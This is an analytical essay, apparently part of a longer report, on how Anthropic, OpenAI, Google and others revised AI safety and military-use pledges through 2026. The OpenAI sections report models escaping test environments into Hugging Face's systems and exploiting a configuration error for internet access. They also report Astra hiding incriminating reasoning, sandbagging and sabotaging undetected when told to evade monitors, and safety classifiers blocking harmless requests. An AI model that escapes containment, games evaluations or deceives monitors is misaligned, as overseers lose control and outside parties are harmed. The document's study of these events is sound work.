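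Version 2.2 followed on May 14, eight days before the release of Claude Opus 4, the first model that Anthropic protected under ASL-3. It changed a single footnote. The ASL-3 security standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. Now it excluded all sophisticated insiders, so Anthropic no longer had to be able to stop a skilled employee from stealing the weights. Anthropic argued that the danger from biological weapons came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, that they were more likely to get past the safeguards with a jailbreak than to obtain stolen weights, and that few employees could steal the weights anyway. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic acted on it just before the standard first applied, when failing to meet it would have delayed a release.

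### The safeguards that the policy produced

The ASL-3 safeguards of May 2025 are the best evidence that the policy changed Anthropic's behaviour. The company built classifiers, AI systems that screen users' messages and Claude's answers and block material that could help with chemical or biological weapons. It paid outsiders to find jailbreaks and limited how much data could leave its systems at once, which makes the weights harder to steal. Anthropic switched on the safeguards when it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, even though it could not show that the model had done so.

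Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. He believes the company would not have become so resistant to jailbreaks without such a policy. Teams with other priorities had to cooperate, because the classifiers had to work inside Anthropic's products and on its partners' platforms, and they frustrated customers by blocking harmless requests. He is less sure that the result justified the effort, and he thinks the effect on security was mixed. Karnofsky has an interest in the policy's reputation, but his account is plausible because a company has little commercial reason to annoy its customers.

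Anthropic says it implemented ASL-3 at reasonable cost, but friction with customers continued. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company cut that model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. The change need not have weakened protection if most of the blocked requests were harmless.

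OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's within months, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have followed Anthropic. They describe these frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

### What changed in version 3.0

Version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026, in the week of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 earlier that month and determined on February 10 that it did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold. It acknowledged that this was getting harder to rule out and that the decision relied on more subjective judgement than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to make a written case that it had identified and mitigated the risks from a model pursuing goals of its own, but would not have required a pause.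 Anthropic published a report on such risks from Opus 4.6 anyway, and two weeks later removed both the threshold and the requirement.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

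| Situation | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| A model could cause a catastrophe and adequate safeguards are not ready | Do not train or deploy it | Explain publicly why the benefits justify the risks |
| A rival passes a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own safeguards, but must admit the overall risk and press for regulation | Anthropic needs no exception, because the strictest safeguards are only recommendations |
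| Someone with basic training could use a model to make a known chemical or biological weapon | Apply ASL-3 | Keep ASL-3 or better, whatever rivals do |
| A state might steal the weights of a highly capable model | Meet a higher security standard | Recommend that standard to the whole industry |

Version 3.0 still includes two promises by Anthropic to delay, in an appendix on competitors. Both concern "highly capable" models, defined as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. The first applies if Anthropic has or will soon have such a model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. Anthropic will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. The second applies if there is strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make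 such an argument. Anthropic will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Anthropic also promises there to try to match any competitor's markedly better safeguard if the cost is comparable, but not necessarily to delay while it does so.

These terms resemble the stag hunt, in which each player does best by matching the others. But they do not cover the situation that worried Anthropic most, a close race with at least one careless rival. One such rival releases Anthropic from both promises to delay, and Anthropic itself decides whether the evidence is strong enough.

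In place of the pause, Anthropic mainly offered disclosure. Every three to six months it must publish a Risk Report on its public models and on any internal models that pose significant extra risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who oversees the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate. If they go ahead largely because rivals create similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the directors, must also approve. External review is required only if the models are highly capable and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. These reports can be detailed. The misalignment section of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) rests on eight claims, for example that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and lists ways in which those claims might be wrong.

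The company also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals it calls ambitious but not "hard commitments". One goal was to build a system that finds jailbreaks at least as well as its bug bounty participants combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company completed this in October 2026, nearly three months early, having started with only "moderate confidence" of success. The Roadmap therefore contains some real work, but Anthropic chooses the goals and grades its own progress, and missing a goal does not oblige it to stop anything.

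### Why Anthropic gave up the pause

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger depends on what all developers do together. If one company pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. The careful company can no longer do safety research on the most capable models and loses influence over public policy, so the world may end up less safe than if it had continued. Anthropic can accept that its own models may do harm and still argue that stopping alone would be worse. Gan's model partly supports this argument, because in the model one lab's restraint achieves little when its rivals keep racing.

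The thresholds also proved more ambiguous than Anthropic had expected. It had hoped that crossing one would be a clear event that could persuade other companies and governments to act. In biology, its models came to pass most of the tests that could be run quickly, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not good evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are also available by the time such a study finishes. A company that paused on evidence like this would struggle to persuade others to join it.

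Anthropic had expected governments to help by the time the required safeguards became too demanding for one company, but they moved slowly, and American politics shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to pass them easily, but it considered this contrary to the spirit of the policy and preferred to admit the problem before reaching those levels. Semafor reported that the chief executives of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulators.

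Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, argued that the old commitments were doing harm. If declaring a threshold crossed could mean years of delay, he said, staff had a reason to conclude that no model had crossed it, which made honest risk assessment harder. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the higher thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to protect the weights from state-backed hackers by then without pausing, or focusing on security so heavily that it amounted to a pause. He had found that unachievable goals distorted people's priorities, though ambitious goals motivated them if they were achievable.

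Karnofsky also denies that a voluntary pause was ever a core aim of such policies, which he had hoped would prepare the way for regulation. He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity, so a pause would strengthen them without making them more cautious. He can imagine circumstances in which Anthropic should pause alone, but doubts that anyone can specify them well enough in advance to justify a binding commitment. This is the general argument for discretion, and it faces the problem Kydland and Prescott illustrated with their flood plain example.

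### What the critics say

Many critics accept that a pause by one company might achieve little, but object that Anthropic benefited from a promise it was not prepared to keep. Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where much of this debate took place, says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company "to a mast", as Ulysses had himself bound so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Some also told him that they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers.

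Habryka is recalling private conversations, but some of the evidence is public. thezvi quotes Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, rebuking a critic who said the policy left unclear when the company would pause. Hubinger had also predicted a substantial chance that the commitments would one day force it to pause. He now says he meant only that the lines were clear, not that Anthropic would never move them. Another employee, Drake Thomas, considers version 3.0 an improvement but concedes that the early text and many employees' statements made the commitments look much more ironclad than they were. He says this reflected "pretty poor judgement", including his own. Habryka exempts Karnofsky, whose comments he found consistent throughout. These accounts are good evidence that staff gave a firmer impression than the text justified, but they don't show that Anthropic's leaders promised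 never to change the policy.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI risk researcher, argues that Anthropic used that impression to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to make the case for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to binding rules. If he is right about the last point, Anthropic is partly responsible for the lack of regulation it later cited as a reason for dropping the pledge. Thomas replies that the voluntary commitments were meant to make regulation more likely by showing that they worked. Neither has evidence of what governments would otherwise have done.

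Anthropic's argument about competitors also has a gap. The old policy already allowed it to lower its safeguards if a careless rival had reached a threshold or was about to. As thezvi points out, the rewrite allowed Anthropic to cross a threshold first. In version 3.0 Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which one developer paused while others pressed on, "has not yet arisen". Williams and Freund defend the decision to rewrite the policy rather than wait and use the old clause, because the clause would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small even when it was not.

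Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, praised the new emphasis on transparency but warned that the lack of a clear trigger could lead to a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises slowly and no single moment sets off an alarm.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they prefer a company that admits this to one that keeps a commitment it won't follow. They still see a drawback, since deploying a model without adequate safeguards would have embarrassed Anthropic more under the old wording. They also think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or board approval before releasing the most capable models. They argue that if collective action is the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation. They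 feared that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the new disclosures. OpenAI had already adopted its own competitor clause.

### The threshold of November 2026

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026, and still listed version 3.4, effective July 8, as current on December 2. One revision strengthened outside scrutiny by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust demand an external review and requiring the Trust to approve the reviewers. Another reduced internal scrutiny by requiring unredacted Risk Reports to go to at least 200 employees, where previously all staff with regular clearance received them. Anthropic also added that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where the appendix on competitors did not require it. Nobody outside the company could show that it had broken this promise, because it only has to consider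 pausing.

The threshold for automated AI research changed more. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), it is met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It is also met if the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress, with automation plausibly a substantial cause. Doubling is a demanding standard. If a normal year of progress is equivalent to multiplying training compute by 9, a year at double the pace is equivalent to multiplying it by 81.

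Anthropic also decided that the threshold would not be met if AI tools were only keeping progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed, however much they contributed. It wanted to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. Anthropic reasoned that steady progress gives less reason to expect this.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the models that Anthropic had on July 15, a week after this revision. METR agreed that the models posed a low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On November 9 the company released a new model in two versions. Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos is for organisations that Anthropic has approved (Anthropic,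 *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The company did not consider Mythos 5.2 to have met the threshold, but called this assessment uncertain. A day later, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), it told prospective shareholders that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models".

The old pledge would probably have faced its first serious test here. The threshold descends from AI R&D-5, at which people at Anthropic had generally understood the old policy to require security against state-backed theft. This might not have led to a pause, because Anthropic's security may have improved since Karnofsky judged such protection out of reach, and the old threshold concerned the abilities of an actual model, while the November decision rested on a forecast. But before training a model that crossed the old threshold, the company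 would have had to meet the security standard, stop, invoke the competitor clause or rewrite the policy, while selling shares to the public. Under version 3.4, the threshold calls for more security research, monitoring and reporting, and possibly an external review, but it does not stop training.

Karnofsky had argued that a company would assess its models more honestly if it did not face drastic consequences for reaching a threshold. The November announcement is consistent with this argument. However, companies selling shares can face legal action for misleading investors, which gave Anthropic a separate reason to be candid.

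### Whether the pledge held

As far as the public record shows, Anthropic never trained or released a model that it had judged to need safeguards it lacked, so it did not breach the pledge as written. The lapses it admitted concerned the timing and methods of its tests. It had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and it published the new text. The change also appears to have been lawful, since the policy was voluntary and Anthropic uses a separate framework to comply with laws such as SB 53. But people who joined or supported the company because its employees had described the pledge as binding still have a fair grievance.

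The pledge to pause did not hold. Anthropic removed it before keeping it would have required a major sacrifice. Its leaders could see that situation coming, expected to find the sacrifice unacceptable, and changed the text in advance. The pledge therefore differs from a limit that nobody has had reason to challenge, such as San Francisco's cap on delivery robots. The ASL-3 safeguards against misuse held better. Anthropic applied them to a major release, lost some goodwill among customers as a result, and kept them when it rewrote the policy. The security standard that accompanied them held less well, since Anthropic had narrowed it eight days before it first applied.

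Anthropic changed its mind partly because of what it had learned since making the pledge. Few people in 2023 knew how hard it would be to interpret tests of biological risk, and the political climate then turned against regulation. But the company already had rivals when it made the pledge, and pausing was always going to hurt it most when they were close behind. It could have made the pledge conditional on their behaviour from the start, though the pledge would then have been less impressive.

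At the end of November 2026, Anthropic voluntarily delayed a training run by at least six weeks and, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026), halted the general release of new advanced models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Amodei, nevertheless calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he does not say what evidence would convince it.

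## OpenAI's risk thresholds and the clauses tied to competitors

OpenAI published its rules for dangerous AI, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, three months after Anthropic published its own. Like Anthropic's policy, the framework sets capability thresholds that trigger safeguards or a stop. Anthropic rewrote its pledge before it had to act on it, but OpenAI reached its highest threshold in the summer of 2026, with a model called GPT-6 Astra, while the rule for that threshold was still in force.

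### What the framework requires

OpenAI rewrote its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. The framework deals only with severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks three categories of ability, each with a High and a Critical level.

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives someone with basic technical training real help in making a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention |
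| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher in 2024 a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or cuts the time needed for a new generation of models to a fifth of what it was in 2024, for several months |

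OpenAI may not deploy a model rated High until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and it must protect the model against theft during development. A High rating in cybersecurity also requires safeguards against a misaligned model before OpenAI uses it on a large scale internally, while a High rating in self-improvement requires only security controls.

The Critical level applies during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. In all three categories, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. This is formally a strict limit on growth, but in April 2025 the Critical standard did not exist. OpenAI had described controls only for High models, and said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. OpenAI would therefore set the conditions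 for resuming its own development, probably when it was already keen to restart.

OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model above "medium" risk (Fortune, 2025). The 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework dropped the low and medium levels and allowed the release of a High model with good enough safeguards. OpenAI considered its old method, which repeated the capability tests with the safeguards switched on, to be flawed. It now assesses each safeguard separately. The change is reasonable, since a dangerous ability that no user can reach does little harm, but it made the limit depend much more on judgement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from the time, found the new structure more sensible but "not much of a commitment" in effect, because OpenAI rarely specifies how confident it must be that a safeguard works.

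OpenAI's managers exercise most of that judgement. A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the test results and makes recommendations, but the chief executive, or a designee, appoints its members and makes the final decision. Leadership can also decide without the group. A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. Nobody outside the company has a veto, and changes to the framework go through the same internal process.

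According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which runs the tests, in July 2026, and OpenAI replied that the team remains.

### When a rival has weaker safeguards

The April 2025 framework also introduced a competitor clause. If another developer builds or releases a system with High or Critical capability but without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements in that category. It must first "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

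Fortune summarised OpenAI's clause as a willingness to consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause is narrower, because it still requires OpenAI to have safeguards after a rival's release. It is also narrower in one respect than the clause Anthropic adopted in 2024, which could apply when a rival was only about to pass a threshold.

The argument for such clauses is that a competitor's release can make safeguards pointless. If anyone can download a model that gives full instructions for an attack, another company's refusal to give the same instructions mostly inconveniences its own customers. But matching a careless rival leaves total risk unchanged only if everyone who would misuse the second model can already use the first, and the first is just as useful to them. Suppose 100 criminals want AI help with a cyberattack, and 60 can get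 it from the rival. The other 40 fail the rival's identity checks or need some skill that only OpenAI's model has. If OpenAI drops its safeguards, all 100 can get help, even though its model is no more loosely guarded than the rival's.

This logic does not apply to accidents. If each company's model has an independent 5% chance of escaping control, running two raises the chance of at least one escape from 5% to 9.75%, so the rival's carelessness hardly reduces the danger that the second model adds. Theft is similar, since a second poorly guarded set of weights gives thieves another target. The argument for matching is therefore much stronger for safeguards against misuse than for those against misalignment or theft, but OpenAI's clause covers them all.

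Small adjustments can also add up. If ten companies each add one percentage point of risk, and each considers its own contribution too small to matter, the total rises by ten points. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival prevents a race to the bottom, but an industry following this rule could still end up only slightly more protective than its least careful member. Williams and Freund had a similar worry about Anthropic's old clause in their analysis for GovAI.

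A company also has to find out what safeguards its rival has. Rivals rarely publish the details, and asking for them may be legally risky. 凤凰网's *AI越强，OpenAI和Anthropic为什么反而想踩刹车？* (2026), a Chinese news report, cites the Financial Times as saying that leading labs fear competition authorities could treat formal coordination on safety as collusion.

Rivals can influence OpenAI's decisions even when it does not invoke the clause. The Safety Advisory Group considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" when deciding whether ordinary safeguards are sufficient, including public evidence of how other companies protect similar models. That part of the framework does not require OpenAI to announce that a rival's conduct changed the decision. An outsider who watches only for public invocations of the clause could therefore miss a case in which competition had lowered OpenAI's standard for safeguards.

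### The pause of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models that the company was testing for offensive cyber skills escaped their isolated test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI code, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with heavy restrictions.

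OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding it for good results) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company used this time to harden its research environments, attack them as an intruder would, and extend its monitoring. Before the incident, it had not monitored every training run in which a model could use tools. The pause did not stop all research, and some work resumed under tighter controls.

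The framework did not require this pause. It requires a halt only for models rated Critical, and OpenAI had not yet given any model that rating. If safeguards fail at the High level, OpenAI must review them but need not stop training. OpenAI chose to stop after an embarrassing failure that had affected another company. This is good evidence that its managers will accept some delay after an incident, but little evidence about whether a threshold alone would have made them do so.

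OpenAI reported that the new safeguards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that monitoring took roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. It now requires monitoring in all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

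### The restriction of Astra in August

The first real test of the Critical threshold came on August 7. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, the night before, the company had concluded it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model not yet on sale that had played no part in the July incident. OpenAI moved Astra to more isolated environments, restricted its access to networks and tools, and paused any internal work with it that did not meet the new security requirements. Eleven days later, a significant number of tasks were still on hold, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work to the new environments first.

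A month later, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gave figures on the effect. The number of GPUs (the chips that train and run AI models) allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2% in the week after August 7. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall and left the total in the workloads OpenAI analysed "largely unchanged".

These percentages also imply Astra's share of the GPUs. For every 100 GPUs that Astra-class models had before the restriction, they lost about 59 and other models gained about 50. Those 50 were a 17.2% rise, so the other models must have started with about 290. Astra's share therefore fell from roughly a quarter to roughly a tenth, while the total number of GPUs fell by about 2%.

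The figures cover only reinforcement learning, not everything OpenAI does with its chips. The starting point was also unusual, because the July pause had already reduced this work, and most of the Astra computing between July 20 and August 6 was used to test safety and security improvements. OpenAI did not trace individual chips from one project to another, but it says the pattern is consistent with researchers switching to other models, which matches what some of them reported.

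The restriction slowed work on the model it covered, but hardly reduced OpenAI's total use of computing power for this kind of training. Such a restriction may be enough if the danger comes from one unusually capable model. It does much less to slow AI progress overall, since methods that researchers develop on weaker models can later help the stronger one. OpenAI concluded that computing power stays valuable when new controls arrive and "will naturally be channeled into alternative uses". Anyone proposing an industry-wide slowdown, as OpenAI has since done, has to decide whether to limit those uses too.

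### Why OpenAI released it

On September 1, OpenAI said that Astra had reached the Critical level, after earlier saying only that it could not rule this out. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model found unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer. It also went from an ordinary account to full control of a hardened operating system. In the same announcement, OpenAI said that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release, and the model went on sale two days later.

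OpenAI based the release on those safeguards and did not cite a rival's conduct, so the competitor clause remains untested. Its measures against misuse were limits on scope. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed requests in tests using jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and said that separate classifiers and account monitoring could catch requests the model failed to refuse. It also initially limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

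OpenAI's case that Astra itself would not behave harmfully relied on a test modelled on the July incident. OpenAI gave each model the hardest tasks from the same cyber evaluation and placed tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to reach those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra was flagged for serious misaligned behaviour about half as often as its predecessor.

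The same overview contains the best argument against the release. OpenAI monitors Astra partly by reading its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it acts. Astra controls this text better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI instructed it to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed. If OpenAI discovers that a High or Critical model has any such ability, the framework requires the case for the model's safeguards to hold despite it.

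OpenAI replied that these findings came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break security restrictions overall. It considers alignment the main protection and monitoring a second layer. The reply is reasonable but incomplete, because a model's ability to hide poor performance in tests also weakens the evidence that it is well aligned. OpenAI acknowledged that it needs ways to check alignment that do not depend on the chain of thought.

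### Did OpenAI follow its own halt rule?

On a strict reading, OpenAI should have stopped all development of Astra once it had good reason to think the model was Critical, and resumed only after writing a Critical standard. It never stopped development entirely. Some training and evaluation continued in August under the stricter controls, and on August 28, four days before announcing the Critical rating, OpenAI restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra.

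A defender could say that the August security requirements were the missing standard, so work that met them could continue. The framework's wording allows this because it does not specify how detailed the standard must be, where OpenAI must publish it, or who must approve it. OpenAI also announced Astra's Critical rating and its approval of the safeguards together, so the public never knew at the same time that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were inadequate.

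When OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical level, it had not yet made the expected update to its framework and still linked to the April 2025 version. It broke no promise, because it had said only that it expected to make the update. But the purpose of writing a standard in advance is to settle it before a valuable model is waiting for approval.

The limit held in part. It changed what OpenAI did, even though this was a significant setback for the company, and OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, did not weaken its text beforehand. But the rule's key term was still undefined when the rule first applied, so it could not constrain OpenAI very tightly. Astra's delay lasted weeks, and OpenAI alone decided when it had done enough.

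### What changed in the autumn

OpenAI promised on August 18 to "evolve" the framework to cover safeguards across training and deployment. No revised version appears among the posts from October 7 to November 9 on OpenAI's *Safety* news page, though the company published a new Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, and Control Room, a system for stopping AI workloads.

Practice changed more visibly than the text. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes separate safeguards for research, employee use and public release. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, a model and its safeguards must now pass a safety review before moving from one stage to the next. Frontier research models train without live internet access, and Control Room can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction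 to halt. If Control Room becomes unavailable, output from these models also stops. This automatic stop is stronger than a written instruction to staff because it doesn't depend on somebody noticing the problem and deciding to act.

By then, OpenAI had paused work again. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after monitors detected a research model using a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It also held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, until the model met safety standards. Product development continued during the September pause. On September 29, OpenAI (2026) added a section on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra, to the model's safety documentation.

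These later delays are encouraging, since OpenAI could have treated the summer as a one-off, but the practice still depends on the company's willingness to continue it. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* covers how serious incidents are reported to outsiders and how the framework's own terms can be changed. Outside pressure is also growing. EconoTimes reports that California sued OpenAI in November over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped from test environments, and asked a court to order safeguards. If the court orders them, OpenAI will not be able to relax them on its own.

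### Pledges across the industry

Companies other than OpenAI and Anthropic have also changed their promises. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, found in its Summer 2026 AI Safety Index that four firms had weakened their pledges to pause. In earlier editions, the institute's staff gathered public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire, and a panel of independent experts gave each company letter grades. The Summer 2025 edition covered seven companies, using 33 indicators in six areas.

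This method is good at catching changes in published text but reveals much less about behaviour inside a company. OpenAI's record in 2026 shows how far the two can differ. A count of weakened pledges also treats a small new exception and a full deletion alike, so readers need to check the wording of each pledge to judge whether the four cases are equally serious. The institute has its own position on AI development, since it organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, but that does not make its count wrong.

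In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test models for dangerous abilities before release, protect unreleased weights and help people recognise AI-generated content. Nine more companies joined over the following year. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 on 30 indicators, using only the companies' public disclosures.

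OpenAI came first with 83%, while the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Of the commitments, this one matters most for the thresholds at OpenAI and Anthropic, because anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the company's safeguards.

A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights, since firms have good reasons to keep security details private. The commitments named no inspector who could check beyond the public record, so a company that had kept its word on security and one that had ignored it could receive the same score. Several of the commitments also applied only to models more powerful than any on the market in 2023, which some of the 16 companies may never have tried to build.

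## Limits on military use of AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have each limited what armed forces may do with their AI. Google and OpenAI removed their limits while no government was publicly threatening them. Anthropic refused when the Pentagon demanded that it drop its last two restrictions, and in March 2026 the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. The pressure on Anthropic came from a customer that could punish it for refusing, whereas pressure on company pledges about dangerous capabilities has come mainly from rivals.

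### Google's weapons pledge

In 2017 Google joined Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. The following spring, more than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work and promise that Google would never build "warfare technology". In June 2018 Google told staff it would not renew the contract, and within days it published its AI Principles.

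The Principles listed applications that Google would not pursue, including weapons and other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", and surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms". Pichai wrote that Google would keep working with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

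This promise was narrower than the one employees had asked for. Software that helps an analyst find a target can also help a rescuer find flood victims, so people can disagree about its principal purpose. Google settled such disagreements itself.

The pledge may have cost Google money once. In October 2018 the company withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its Principles. It also said parts of the contract required government certifications it lacked, and most observers expected Amazon to win anyway. Google may therefore have given up only a slim chance of winning. In December 2022, with the same pledge in force, it became one of four companies sharing a successor contract worth up to $9 billion.

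On February 4, 2025, Google deleted its list of AI applications it would not pursue. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, explained in a blog post that AI had become a general-purpose technology and that countries were competing to lead it. They argued that democracies should win, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security.

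A serious argument for this view is that if the most careful companies in democracies refuse military work, those countries' armed forces may end up with worse AI than their adversaries, or buy it from less careful suppliers. But the old pledge already allowed most defence work, and the argument doesn't explain why Google also needed to drop its restriction on surveillance. In the new text, Google promises "appropriate human oversight" and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. These commitments are so general that an outsider would struggle to show that Google had broken them.

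### OpenAI's ban on military use

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's usage policies prohibited "military and warfare" uses. The Intercept, a news site, reported two days later that a rewrite had removed the phrase. The new policies still barred customers from using OpenAI's services to harm people or to develop or use weapons.

OpenAI said it wanted clearer rules and wanted to allow some national security work, such as the cybersecurity tools it was developing with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which the old ban might not have permitted. The explanation is reasonable, since a ban on all military use could cover an army doctor's paperwork. But the old ban was easy to check because it depended largely on who the customer was. Checking the new one requires knowing what a military customer does with the model, often on classified systems.

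OpenAI's defence work then grew quickly. In December 2024 it agreed to work with Anduril, a weapons manufacturer, on anti-drone systems. In June 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million to develop prototypes for uses that included "warfighting". OpenAI is not known to have wanted any contract that depended on removing the ban in January 2024, so there was no clear case in which keeping the ban would have cost it money.

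### The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons

Since 2012, the Pentagon has had its own limit on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, which it reissued on January 25, 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It requires designers to build these systems so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

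The directive requires human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but a person need not approve each shot. The US government told other countries in 2018 that "appropriate" is a flexible term, and that the right level of human judgement varies with the weapon, the type of warfare and the situation. A commander who sends an armed drone to search a defined area for enemy radar may satisfy the directive even if the drone chooses which radar to hit.

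The directive adds procedural requirements to this loose standard. Developers must test such weapons under realistic conditions. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development begins and again before the armed forces receive them. Exemptions include some supervised systems that defend bases and ships against incoming attacks. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review, but not the legal review, if there is an urgent military need.

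The Pentagon therefore writes and interprets the directive's limits on autonomy, and can waive them. The 2023 version was still in force in February 2026, when OpenAI's new Pentagon contract cited it by date. Because the directive is departmental policy, the Secretary of Defense can rewrite it without a vote in Congress, although the department must notify Congress of changes.

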